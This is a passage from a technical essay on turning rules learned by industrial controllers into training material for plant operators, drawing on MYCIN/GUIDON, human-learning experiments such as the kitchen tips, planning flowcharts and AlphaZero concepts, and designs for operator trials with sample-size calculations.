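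The results also show the limits of such guarantees. For most types of fault left out of training, the typical error was about 10 to 13 flights. For faults in the fan alone, it was 19.6 flights, because average readings from level flight don't reveal fan damage well. The damage score rose only part of the way, so the model predicted too many remaining flights. A proof about the rules would still have held, because it concerns the estimated damage, not the actual state of the fan.

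A proof about surrogate rules does not automatically apply to the controller they copy. To extend it, an auditor needs a limit on how much the two outputs can differ in any state. A small average difference is not enough, because the difference could still be large in some states. If the surrogate's output never exceeds 0.4 and the controller's output never differs from it by more than 0.05, the controller's output never exceeds 0.45.

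## Turning learned rules into training material for operators

If a learned controller runs a plant better than its operators do, the operators may be able to learn from it. Fuzzy control began with knowledge going the other way, from operators to programs.

### Rules that came from operators

Mamdani and Assilian, in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted in 1999), set out to study how people could interact with a learning controller. According to Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, the controller had to run a real steam engine, which ran out of water before the controller learned anything useful from scratch. The researchers therefore started it with rules that a human operator had put into words. These rules compared favourably with a carefully tuned conventional controller, and further learning only made the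 controller worse.

The Danish engineers who automated cement kilns combined this idea with rules of thumb from a 1972 textbook for kiln operators. *Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (Jantzen, 1998) reprints part of the textbook, which has columns for the condition, the action and the reason. For instance, if oxygen is low but the temperatures in the burning zone and at the back of the kiln are right, the operator should reduce the fuel slightly to raise the oxygen. A fuzzy rule includes only the condition and the action, because the controller can work without the reason.

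People have more trouble using a rule without knowing the reason for it. Gaines and Shaw quote two rules from a training manual for lime kilns. When the burning zone is slightly too cold, the operator should speed up a fan and increase the fuel. When it is drastically too cold, the operator should slow the kiln and reduce the fuel. A trainee who knew only the first rule would probably give a very cold kiln even more fuel instead of less.

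### What medical students needed besides the rules

The main attempt to teach people from a program's rules comes from medicine. Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human experts, and the researchers and physicians built up about 450 rules over four years. The rules have the same IF-THEN form as fuzzy rules but aren't fuzzy, and many of their conclusions come with a number for the strength of the evidence. William Clancey, a member of the project, wrote a second program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from the same rules.

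*Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes how GUIDON worked. The student acted as a consultant and received a case from a library of more than 100, then asked for further facts and proposed organisms that might be causing the infection. GUIDON had MYCIN's complete solution, so it could compare the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's, give hints and set quiz questions. It also estimated which rules the student already knew.

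In a sample session, a patient has meningitis and severe burns, and the student asks why the burns are relevant. GUIDON answers that MYCIN will use them to conclude that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* might be present, citing rule 578. This answer describes the program correctly but only restates the rule. The rule's file also contained a physician's explanation that a fresh burn is briefly sterile, but bacteria then settle on it and invade the tissue underneath by the fifth day. Rule 578 doesn't mention time, so a student who knew only the rule would have no reason to ask when the patient was burned.

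In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey found that the rules alone were not enough to teach from. One example is among MYCIN's simplest rules, which is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

A student who has only memorised this rule can't tell when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, a doctor may have to prescribe the drug anyway, because black teeth are the lesser harm. The reason for the rule includes both a process in the body and a judgement about how bad the result is, and the exception depends on that judgement.

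Knowing the mechanism also helps when no rule fits. People in the San Francisco Bay Area once caught a fungal meningitis that normally required travel to the San Joaquin Valley, because unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A doctor who understands how the infection spreads can work that out, but MYCIN's rules could not represent this explanation.

Clancey divides the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. Another MYCIN rule illustrates all three. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, and the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, the rule lists *E. coli* and two similar bacteria as possible causes.

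- Support is the reason the rule is correct. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- Structure is how the rule's terms relate to other concepts. Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria belong to a group that is an unusual cause of meningitis.
- Strategy is when to consider the rule. A doctor thinks of common causes before unusual ones, and asks about weakened defences in general before asking about steroids.

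MYCIN's strategy was hidden in the order of its rules' conditions. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism. The age check only keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but in the printed rule it looks like any other condition, as if age were evidence about the infection. MYCIN also tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, so a student who imitated its questions would have learned an arbitrary sequence.

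Clancey also sorts the rules by what justifies them:

| Justification | What connects the condition to the conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Properties that define a class | An organism's shape, staining and response to oxygen suggest its genus |
| Cause | A process | Steroids allow bacteria already in the body to cause an infection |
| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient isn't pregnant |
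| Domain fact | A definition within the field | A drug that the gut absorbs poorly was not adequately administered if the patient swallowed it |

For most of these, naming the fact or definition is enough. Causal rules need a longer explanation, which could go on indefinitely. A full account of why tetracycline discolours teeth, for example, would soon reach the chemistry of bonding. Clancey recommends stopping once the explanation connects to something the student already understands. Most people are satisfied to hear that tetracycline discolours teeth, because they already know that side effects are a reason to avoid a drug.

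Even the experts often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. Clancey's group later rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy written out separately, and spent many hours with the original authors working out what the parts of the rules were for.

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer treated justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. People can give any number of justifications for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances. Clancey preferred a design rationale, which records what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it.

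Clancey also criticised the project's assumption that experts pass knowledge to a program, which then passes it to students. Students also need to know what the rules leave out, when they mislead and where practitioners disagree. Clancey would have liked to give students the original MYCIN, show them cases it handled well, and then challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it would fail and to explain why. Clancey suggested this in hindsight and had not tried it.

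### Finding a reason when nobody wrote the rule

Nobody wrote a learned controller's rules, so there is no author to spend those hours with. Training kept each rule because the controller as a whole scored well, and that score may come from an error in the simulation or from a correlation that will not last.

Having an expert explain the finished rule may not resolve this, since people can also find convincing reasons for bad rules. Most engineers could justify opening the steam valve when the pump current is high, even though that rule fails when the bearing seizes. So a proposed reason is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the plant or in a simulator.

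Clancey's later idea of justification suits learned rules better than his earlier one. A learned rule has no author who can explain what it was meant to do, but anyone with a simulator can remove the rule, run the simulated plant and record what goes wrong.

### From a rule to a lesson

Turning a learned rule into training material could take four steps:

1. Find states in which operators and the controller choose different actions, and check in a simulator whether the difference affects the result. If the operators' action works better, the controller needs correcting and there is nothing to teach.
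2. Find out which rule causes the difference, and test whether people can safely follow its text.
3. Compress the rule into advice that a person can remember and apply, and test the advice by how well the plant runs when someone follows it.
4. Add the reason in the plant, the limits of the advice and the signs that it is failing.

Rule B in the tank controller (IF the temperature is rising THEN open the valve 40%) is an example. Suppose the tank's operators check it every ten minutes and set the valve by temperature alone. At 75.5 °C they open the valve 54.3%, whether the liquid is warming or steady. The controller also opens it 54.3% when the temperature is steady, but only 50% when the liquid is warming by 0.9 °C per minute. Without rule B, the controller would open it 54.3% in both cases, so the rule accounts for the whole difference.

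We need a model of the tank to find out whether 4.3 percentage points matter. Suppose an opening of 50% eventually holds the temperature steady, and every 10 points above that eventually warm the liquid by 1 °C per minute. The steam heats a metal coil first, so each minute the warming rate closes only a fifth of the remaining gap to its eventual value. The target is 80 °C, and the liquid spoils above 81 °C.

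The table shows the temperature after ten minutes if nobody touches the valve, both for this tank and for an imaginary one whose coil responds immediately:

| Valve setting | Where it comes from | Delayed coil | Immediate coil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.3% | Operators' habit | 81.9 °C | 79.8 °C |
| 50% | Controller | 79.5 °C | 75.5 °C |
| 40% | Text of rule B | 74.0 °C | 65.5 °C |

The small difference is enough to spoil the liquid, so it is worth teaching. But the text of Rule B would be bad advice, because a trainee who opened the valve 40% because the temperature was rising would end up with a colder tank than at the start. The rule works in the controller only because the formula averages it with the other rules.

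Below the target, rule B always lowers the opening when it is active alongside the other two rules, because its conclusion of 40% is lower than theirs. We can therefore turn it into a correction that takes 5 points off the usual setting for every degree per minute of warming. In the example state this gives 49.8%, and the liquid reaches 79.4 °C after ten minutes.

The advice doesn't have to match the controller exactly. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) describes a similar approach for a program that plays a Mario video game. The method first extracts rules that give an overview of the program's behaviour, then refines them where necessary, judging them by the game performance they produce rather than by how accurately they match the program. For operators, the test of the rules should also reflect how often a person will adjust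 the valve.

When the tank is 3 to 5 degrees below target and warming by up to 1 degree per minute, the short rule keeps the liquid below 80 °C for the full ten minutes. But when the tank is 8 degrees below target and warming by 2 degrees per minute, the short rule gives a setting of 56.7% and the liquid reaches 84.6 °C. Even the controller's own setting, 52.6%, would take it to 82.4 °C if held for ten minutes. The controller avoids this by recomputing the setting every minute, so an operator who copied its settings exactly, but less often, would still spoil the liquid.

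The last column of the table gives results for a coil with no delay, as a test of why rule B works. With that coil, the operators' setting works better than the controller's, so rule B is useful in this state because of the delay. Heat already in the coil will keep warming the liquid, and the operator has to allow for it.

The delay in the simulator could be wrong, so someone should check it on the real tank. When the tank is 4.5 degrees below target and warming by 0.9 degrees per minute, an operator can set the valve to 50% and leave it there. The model predicts that the liquid will warm by another 4.5 degrees, most of it within ten minutes. If the liquid stops warming after one degree, both the simulator and the lesson need correcting.

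The finished lesson could look like this:

| Part | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Advice | If the tank is 3 to 5 degrees below target and warming, take 5 points off your usual valve setting for every degree per minute of warming. |
| Reason | Heat already in the coil will continue to warm the liquid, which spoils above 81 °C. |
| Limits | Use this for warming of up to 1 degree per minute, and check again after ten minutes. If the tank is colder or warming faster, adjust the valve more often. |
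| Signs of failure | If warming stops well short of the target, more cold liquid may be flowing in. If the tank is still warming quickly after ten minutes, the valve may be stuck open. |

As with tetracycline, knowing the reason for a rule helps people recognise exceptions. An operator who knows that a large inflow of cold liquid is about to start can expect it to use up the heat in the coil, and may decide not to reduce the valve opening. If the next batch can tolerate 85 °C and a customer needs it urgently, slight overheating may be better than a delay. Neither exception is apparent from the rule "IF the temperature is rising THEN open the valve 40%".

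Trainers could also adapt Clancey's exercise by giving trainees the simulator and asking them to make the advice fail. Changing the inflow or the coil's delay would make it fail, and the trainees would have to explain why. Experiments with operators would be needed to test whether the exercise helps them run the tank better.

### What industrial projects have tried

Most of the closest industrial work has focused on making controllers readable, which would help to shorten a rule but not to find the reason for it. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018), in *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*, trained fuzzy rules on a simulation that imitates the difficulties of controlling gas and wind turbines, such as noise and delayed effects. Genetic programming, which recombines and mutates candidate rule sets, automatically selected the measurements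 and the number of rules. It produced a simpler controller than their earlier swarm method, with a slightly lower penalty (5,635 compared with 5,700).

The experiments measured simplicity with a weighted count of the controller's parts and involved no operators. A controller with few parts can still be hard for a person to use. For example, the measurements selected for the swarm method included a velocity from seven time steps earlier and a consumption figure from 13 steps earlier, both of which an operator would have to look up. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017), from the same research group, states only the expectation that experts will accept interpretable controllers more readily, and notes that some might not like fuzzy rules.

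A method from the University of Coimbra distils a complex neuro-fuzzy network into a simpler fuzzy model. *Researchers develop new method to improve interpretability and trust in AI models for industry* (Machado, 2025) describes tests on data from a sulphur recovery unit and a cement mill. The simple model reproduced the complex one accurately and identified factors behind events such as spikes in harmful gas emissions. Both models describe how the process behaves, so their rules, unlike a controller's, could suggest why something happens in the plant. But these are surrogate rules learned from data, so the factors they identify would still need to be tested by experiment. The university's announcement also says that the method helps operators understand different situations and promises to increase trust significantly, but it reports results only for the models, not for people.

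Distillation can also produce a controller that works well enough to replace the original. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) tested this using data from the Belgian offshore wind farm Norther and a simulator of imbalance costs, which are the charges for delivering more or less power than planned. The original neural network reduced these costs by 93%. The readable version reduced them by 82%, more than a distilled decision tree or the price threshold that the industry often uses.

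The researchers conclude that the wind farm can justify the readable controller's actions to stakeholders because the model is transparent. But Clancey found that MYCIN's rules, which were also transparent, didn't contain their own justifications.

Operators were more involved in EXPLAIN, a European project with 15 partners that ran from 2022 to 2025. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), covers work in mining, pulp production, power generation and electronics. It deals mainly with explanations added to forecasting and fault-detection models, not with fuzzy controllers. The researchers interviewed operators, built dashboards for them and revised the designs after trials.

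The trials give direct evidence of what operators prefer. In a mining process, operators found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of prediction models, and some had difficulty with the uncertainty bands. They liked seeing how similar past situations had turned out, but were confused when the dashboard drew old trends over current ones. In a power plant, operators gave their highest rating to a display of the measurements that contributed most to an alarm, because it would help a colleague in the field locate the fault. They wanted the AI to raise alerts and leave the decisions to them.

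According to the guidebook, many explanation methods rank measurements by correlation, whereas operators think about cause and effect in the process. Because operators in evaluation sessions tend to talk about the process, the guidebook recommends that organisers steer them back to the AI's output. That makes sense for testing a display, but when writing training material, the conversation about the process may be the more useful part, because operators can suggest reasons and exceptions that someone can then test.

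Other benefits described in the guidebook are only expected. For example, the researchers added plain-language explanations to the power plant's dashboard after the trial and believe these will be valuable. The guidebook also reprints a questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "The explanation was easy to understand". Such ratings measure an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness. The guidebook recommends combining questionnaires with interviews and realistic tasks, but notes that experienced operators are hard to recruit and often too busy to take part.

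Trainers can do some of the preparation without taking much of the operators' time. In the power plant trial, operators found past cases especially helpful when the cases came with logbook entries that suggested solutions. A trainer could use the same kind of logbook to find occasions when operators chose a different action from the controller's, replay them in a simulator, and ask the operators only about those where the difference mattered.

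## Testing whether operators learn from the explanations

Operators can like a lesson drawn from a controller's rules, follow it every day, and still be unable to run the plant without it. Suppose a plant teaches its operators to open the steam valve less while the tank is warming. Four different results could count as success:

| Outcome | How to test it on the tank | What a good result leaves open |
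|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Operators rate how clear and useful the lesson is | Whether it changes what they do |
| Predicting the controller | Operators say where the controller will set the valve in new states | Whether they could run the tank themselves |
| Performing with the aid | Operators run a simulated tank with the lesson in view | Whether they remember any of it |
| Performing without the aid | Operators run the tank weeks later without the lesson, or after the plant has changed | How they would cope with changes outside the test |

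Only the last outcome shows that the operator has learned from the controller. Few experiments measure it, and the other three outcomes can be poor predictors of it.

### Tips for managing a kitchen

In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) recruited people online to manage a virtual kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds, and try to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The minimum is 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the minimum rises to 34.

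The researchers looked for the single IF-THEN tip that would help people most:

1. They computed $Q^*(s,a)$, the best total result still possible after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
2. They recorded how 355 people played the two versions without the tips under test.
3. For each candidate tip $\rho$, they went through the recorded decisions, replaced the player's action wherever the tip applied, and added up the values.
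4. They chose the tip with the highest total.

This is the same as choosing the tip with the largest total gain over what players actually did,

$$G(\rho) = \sum_{(s,a)} \big[\,Q^*(s, a_\rho) - Q^*(s, a)\,\big],$$

where the sum covers the recorded decisions to which the tip applies, $a$ is the player's action and $a_\rho$ is the tip's. The method therefore finds the disagreement between people and the best policy that costs people most. It assumes that a tip barely changes which states players get into, and the researchers saw no substantial change.

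New players received the computed tip, no tip, the tip that earlier players recommended most often, or a tip that copied frequent actions of the best policy whether or not they mattered. In the normal version (1,317 players), the computed tip was "Chef should never plate". Players who saw it finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average, and 35% achieved the best possible result, compared with 24 to 29% in the other groups. In the harder version (1,011 players), the computed tip was "Server should cook twice". Players who saw it averaged 37.1 steps, and 19% achieved the best result, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

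Earlier players had recommended "Server should cook once", which is wrong because the best policy has the server cook twice. But more players followed this tip than the correct one, and their comments on it, reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), were more favourable. The correct tip looked absurd because the server cooks slowly, but the share of players who followed it more than doubled over four rounds as they tried it out. A trainer who had chosen between the two tips by questionnaire would have taught the wrong one.

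Getting people to follow good advice didn't improve their results much either. In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues paid some of them to follow the correct tip for two rounds. Two rounds after the payments stopped, compliance was still 18% higher than among players who had only seen the tip, but the paid players finished just 0.4 steps sooner. When the researchers also told players that high performers followed the tip, compliance rose by 13% and speed hardly changed. A player who follows the tip and has the server cook twice still has to work out what everyone else should do in the meantime.

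Some players worked this out. Players with the computed tip also picked up parts of the best strategy that the tip didn't mention, such as having the server chop once. This suggests real learning, but the tip stayed on the screen until the last round. After the chef left, players also received a new tip for the new kitchen, so they never had to adapt an old one themselves.

### Flowcharts for planning

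In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) gave people a whole strategy as a flowchart. In their game, a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths and gains or loses money at each step. The amounts are hidden, and revealing one costs $1. The researchers computed the best strategy for deciding what to reveal and when to stop, then fitted simpler rules to it. When the largest amounts are at the top of the tree, for example, people who follow the flowchart look there first and stop looking once they find $48, the highest amount.

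The table gives medians for people without and with the flowchart:

| Version of the game | People | Clicks that fit the flowchart | Score, as a share of the best strategy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest amounts last | 78 and 79 | 46.6% and 74.1% | 83.2% and 92.1% |
| Largest amounts first | 70 and 76 | 44.7% and 65.7% | 75.8% and 81.1% |
| Same range everywhere | 60 and 59 | 33.5% and 54.0% | 42.9% and 66.5% |

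In the second version, people given the flowchart followed it much more closely than the control group did, but the difference in score was not statistically significant. People tend to check the nearest amounts first anyway, which is the right strategy in that version, and the flowchart helped most where people's own habits worked badly.

People using the flowchart had it throughout the test and earned their bonus for following it rather than for their score. So the experiments show that the strategy works when people follow it. A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared flowcharts with feedback on whether the first move was right. The median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback, and the researchers conclude that flowcharts convey strategies better. But both groups kept their flowchart or feedback until the end, so the experiment can't show which group would have done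 better without it.

### What people keep when the help stops

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, took the help away after training. They used almost the same game, with a spider in a web and the largest amounts at the edge. During training, a program compared each click with the computed best strategy. After a poor click, it imposed a delay and highlighted what the person should have looked at instead. A second group received feedback only on their moves, such as "You should have gone left", and a third practised without feedback.

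Everyone then played without feedback. On this scale, 0 is the score of a random path and 100 is the score of the best strategy:

| Test | Feedback on clicks | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |

The harder game required people to plan five steps ahead instead of three, charged three times as much for information and had a different story, about flights. People who received feedback on their clicks outperformed those who received no feedback by 0.59 standard deviations in the same game and 0.44 in the harder one. In another experiment, people took the harder test 24 hours after training, and those who had received feedback on their clicks still did best, averaging 81.2.

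This is the best evidence so far that people can learn from a computed policy and retain what they learned, but they learned from corrections during practice, not from reading rules. In the harder game the largest amounts were still at the end, so starting from the destination still worked. The game therefore didn't test whether people would notice if that strategy stopped working.

Feedback on moves failed in the game, so telling plant operators afterwards that the controller would have set the valve to 50% may teach them very little, even though this is the obvious way to use a controller for training. Pointing out that they set the valve without checking how fast the tank was warming would be closer to what worked in the game.

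A one-day delay is also short for a test of learning. *The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition* reports that AI-based tutoring helped most on tasks close to the practised skill, and that its effects were weak on new topics and after a delay.

Teaching experts is a harder test than teaching people new to a game, because experts have less to learn from a computed policy. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't seem to use, and taught them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then solved new puzzles. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's move rose for all four, from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%.

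Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages. The percentages fit 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one puzzles. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could come from practice or familiarity with the surprising moves that the puzzles reward. A correct answer meant AlphaZero's move, so the test measured how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so its move is usually a good one, but the grandmasters didn't play games to show that they had become stronger. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that such teaching is possible at the highest human level. That is a reasonable conclusion from an encouraging pilot, but four people are too few to show how large the effect is. Adding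 puzzles on untaught concepts would have provided a control without more grandmasters.

### Fuzzy rules that taught probability

One classroom experiment used fuzzy rules, but students never saw them. In *Leveraging Fuzzy Logic Towards More Explainable Reinforcement Learning-Induced Pedagogical Policies*, Hostetter, Abdelshiheed and colleagues built a controller for software that teaches probability. For each of 12 problems, the controller decided whether a student should solve it alone, study a worked solution or complete a partly worked one. They trained a neural network on records of 1,307 earlier students, copied it into a smaller network that made the same choice about 87% of the time, and converted the copy into 51 fuzzy rules.

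The researchers randomly assigned 196 students to these fuzzy rules, to rules written by experts, or to choosing for themselves, and analysed the results of 170. After adjustment for first-test scores, the fuzzy group scored significantly higher on the final test than both other groups. Group assignment accounted for about 14% of the variation in final scores that the first test didn't explain. When gains were measured as a share of the possible improvement, the fuzzy group did better than the students who chose for themselves, but not significantly better than the group given the experts' rules.

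The fuzzy rules made good decisions, but a teacher could hardly learn from them. One of the printed rules recommends a partly worked problem if $x_3$ and $x_6$ are present and $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are absent. Each $x$ is a unit of the small network that combines 142 facts about the student. Testing whether human tutors can learn from the rules would mean giving them the rules and measuring whether they then choose better exercises on their own.

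As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which plant, grid or vehicle operators learned from fuzzy rules and then worked without them. The German Aerospace Center had not yet run its planned studies with drone operators when its researchers described their system, and the EXPLAIN project mainly recorded operators' preferences. The evidence on teaching from computed policies comes from online games, chess and a planning task, so it can help in designing a trial with operators but does not predict the result.

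### Whether an unfaithful explanation can teach

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of meaningless highlights that still help users suggests that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The kitchen experiment supports this, and also shows that a faithful explanation can fail to help. The tip "Server should cook once" contradicts the best policy, but players who saw it did better than players with no tip, although nobody can reach the best result while following it. "Sous-chef should plate twice" accurately describes the best policy, yet players who saw it did worse than players with no tip. It concerns the end of the game, when little can be changed, and doesn't address cooking, where players lose time.

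Skirzyński and colleagues' flowcharts are inexact too. In the version with the same range of amounts everywhere, the flowchart's strategy earns 7.03 on average, about a quarter less than the 9.33 earned by the strategy it simplifies. People scored 4.00 without the flowchart, less than half of what the original strategy earns, and 6.20 with it, so an inexact rule can still help people who do much worse without it.

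Learning the rules is dangerous when they call for a different action from the controller's. In the earlier example, the network sets the valve from a flow meter, but its surrogate rules use the pump current. Operators who learn those rules will run the tank well while the pump works properly. When the pump's bearing seizes, the network closes the valve to 20%, but the operators open it to 60% and overheat the liquid.

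Whether such a rule is worth teaching depends on how often this happens. If the rule saves an amount $g$ on a normal shift and costs an amount $\ell$ on a shift when it fails, and it fails on a fraction $p$ of shifts, it pays only if

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,\ell.$$

A rule that saves €100 of steam per shift but spoils a €20,000 batch when it fails loses money if it fails more than about once in 200 shifts. An ordinary test would probably miss such a fault. If the fault affects 1% of states, 20 randomly chosen test states have only an 18% chance of including one of them, so the trainer has to add such states deliberately.

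An unfaithful explanation can also make a better lesson. If the controller is the one that relies on the pump current, a trainer should teach operators to judge by the flow, which is what affects the tank. They would then outperform the controller when the bearing seizes. But they also need to know that the controller relies on the current, or they won't realise that it is about to overheat the tank. Operators therefore need an explanation that is true of the plant to run it by hand, and also one that is faithful to the controller if they are to supervise it and know when to take over.

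### Losing skill while the controller works

Plants that teach operators from a controller have usually handed it much of the work. Operators who watch the controller set the valve get less practice at doing it themselves, and may lose skill even as their explanations improve. An on-screen aid can have a similar effect if operators read off a setting instead of judging the state of the tank. In simulated control rooms, people with a decision aid can react faster but know less about what the plant is doing.

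A trial should test operators at the start and, if the plant can spare the people, include a group that keeps running the tank by hand. Suppose all operators score 60 out of 100 at the start. Six weeks later, when they have to take over, those who watched the controller without explanations score 50, and those who watched it with rule traces score 60. The traces made a difference of 10 points, but the operators who saw them know no more than they did before. A third group that kept running the tank by hand might have scored 65. If the trial compared only the first two groups' final scores, slower forgetting could look like learning.

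### A trial for the tank

A trial that measures all four outcomes could go as follows:

1. All operators run a simulated tank without help, to establish their starting level.
2. The trainer assigns them at random to three groups. The first gets no explanation, the second gets rule traces, and the third gets the same traces with the reason in the plant for each rule and the limits within which it works. All groups watch the controller handle the same episodes and train for the same length of time.
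3. Right after training, operators rate their material, predict the controller's valve setting in new states, and run the tank with the material in view.
4. Six weeks later, they run the tank without the material or the controller. The test includes ordinary states, a changed plant, such as one whose heating coil responds more slowly, and states in which they should break the rule.
5. The simulator scores what happens to the liquid, such as how far it ends up from 80 °C and whether it spoils. Agreement with the controller doesn't count.

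The second and third groups should see identical rules. If the third group also received shorter or better-worded advice, nobody could tell whether the reasons or the wording had helped. The traces may do harm if operators take rule B literally, and a simulator is the right place to test this.

The best test of whether the reasons helped is to give operators situations in which they should break the rule, because someone who has learned only the rule has no reason to make an exception. Suppose the tank is at 75.5 °C and warming by 0.9 °C per minute. Operators following the lesson about warming would reduce the valve opening from their usual 54.3% to 49.8%. But they know that cold liquid is about to flow in, which will cool the tank by 0.5 °C per minute. In the simple tank model used earlier, following the lesson leaves the liquid at 74.4 °C after ten minutes, colder than at the start. Keeping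 the usual setting brings it to 76.9 °C, and opening the valve to 59% brings it to 79.5 °C.

The test should contain equal numbers of states where the rule holds and states where it fails. With ten of each, an operator who always follows the rule or always ignores it gets ten of the 20 right. Only operators who can tell the two kinds of state apart will do better.

Clancey's experience with MYCIN's medical rules suggests that the second and third groups will do about equally well in ordinary states, and that the third will do better when the rule should be broken. If the second group predicts the controller well but runs the changed plant no better than the first, it has learned about the controller but not about the tank. The researchers should name the main outcome beforehand, so that they don't pick the most flattering result afterwards. That outcome should be the score after six weeks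 in the changed plant and in the states that call for an exception.

### How many operators

The number of operators depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Write $d$ for this difference in standard deviations. If operators' scores typically vary by 10 points around their average, $d = 0.5$ means 5 points. For a comparison of two groups, the approximate number in each is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

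The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For $d = 0.5$ this gives about 63 operators per group. A more exact calculation gives 64, so three groups require 192. If the true effect is 0.44, as in Callaway and colleagues' harder game, each group needs about 82.

Hostetter and colleagues lost 13% of their students between assignment and analysis. At that rate, the trainer would have to recruit about 74 operators per group to end up with 64. Adjusting for scores on the first test reduces the number needed, because it accounts for differences that existed before training. If scores on the first and last tests correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variation in final scores, and about 33 operators per group are enough.

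### When the plant has twelve operators

Most plants don't have 192 operators, or even 99. With twelve operators split into two groups of six, a trial has only about a 12% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It would reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations, far larger than any in the experiments above. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the lessons work.

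It is better to compare each operator's own scores across the different forms of lesson. An operator can't unlearn a lesson, so each form needs separate lessons on different parts of the plant. With six lessons, each operator gets two without explanation, two with traces, and two with traces and reasons. The trainer rotates the assignment so that every lesson appears equally often in each form. With twelve operators, this design can detect a difference between two forms of about 0.9 standard deviations of the within-operator differences, which usually vary much less than scores do between operators. If operators' scores on the two forms correlate at about 0.84, the design can detect the original half a standard deviation. Using more test states for each lesson makes the scores steadier and raises that correlation.

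The simplest analysis is to count how many of the twelve operators do better with each form. If the two forms were equally good, the probability of ten or more operators doing better with the same one would be about 4%, so ten is just enough for the usual 5% level.

In this design, an operator who has seen reasons for two lessons may start looking for reasons in the others, which would make the forms look more alike than they are. Another option is to start each operator's training in a randomly chosen week and give all the operators a short test without help every week. If scores rise after each operator's start and not before, neither a change in the plant nor ordinary practice is likely to explain the rise.

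Plants with similar equipment can also agree on one simulator and one set of lessons and pool their results. A first trial with engineering students can identify lessons that nobody understands so they can be removed, but it can't show whether a lesson helps an operator with twenty years of experience. With so few operators, the trainer should report each person's scores before and after, as Schut and colleagues did for the grandmasters, because an average could hide one operator who got worse.
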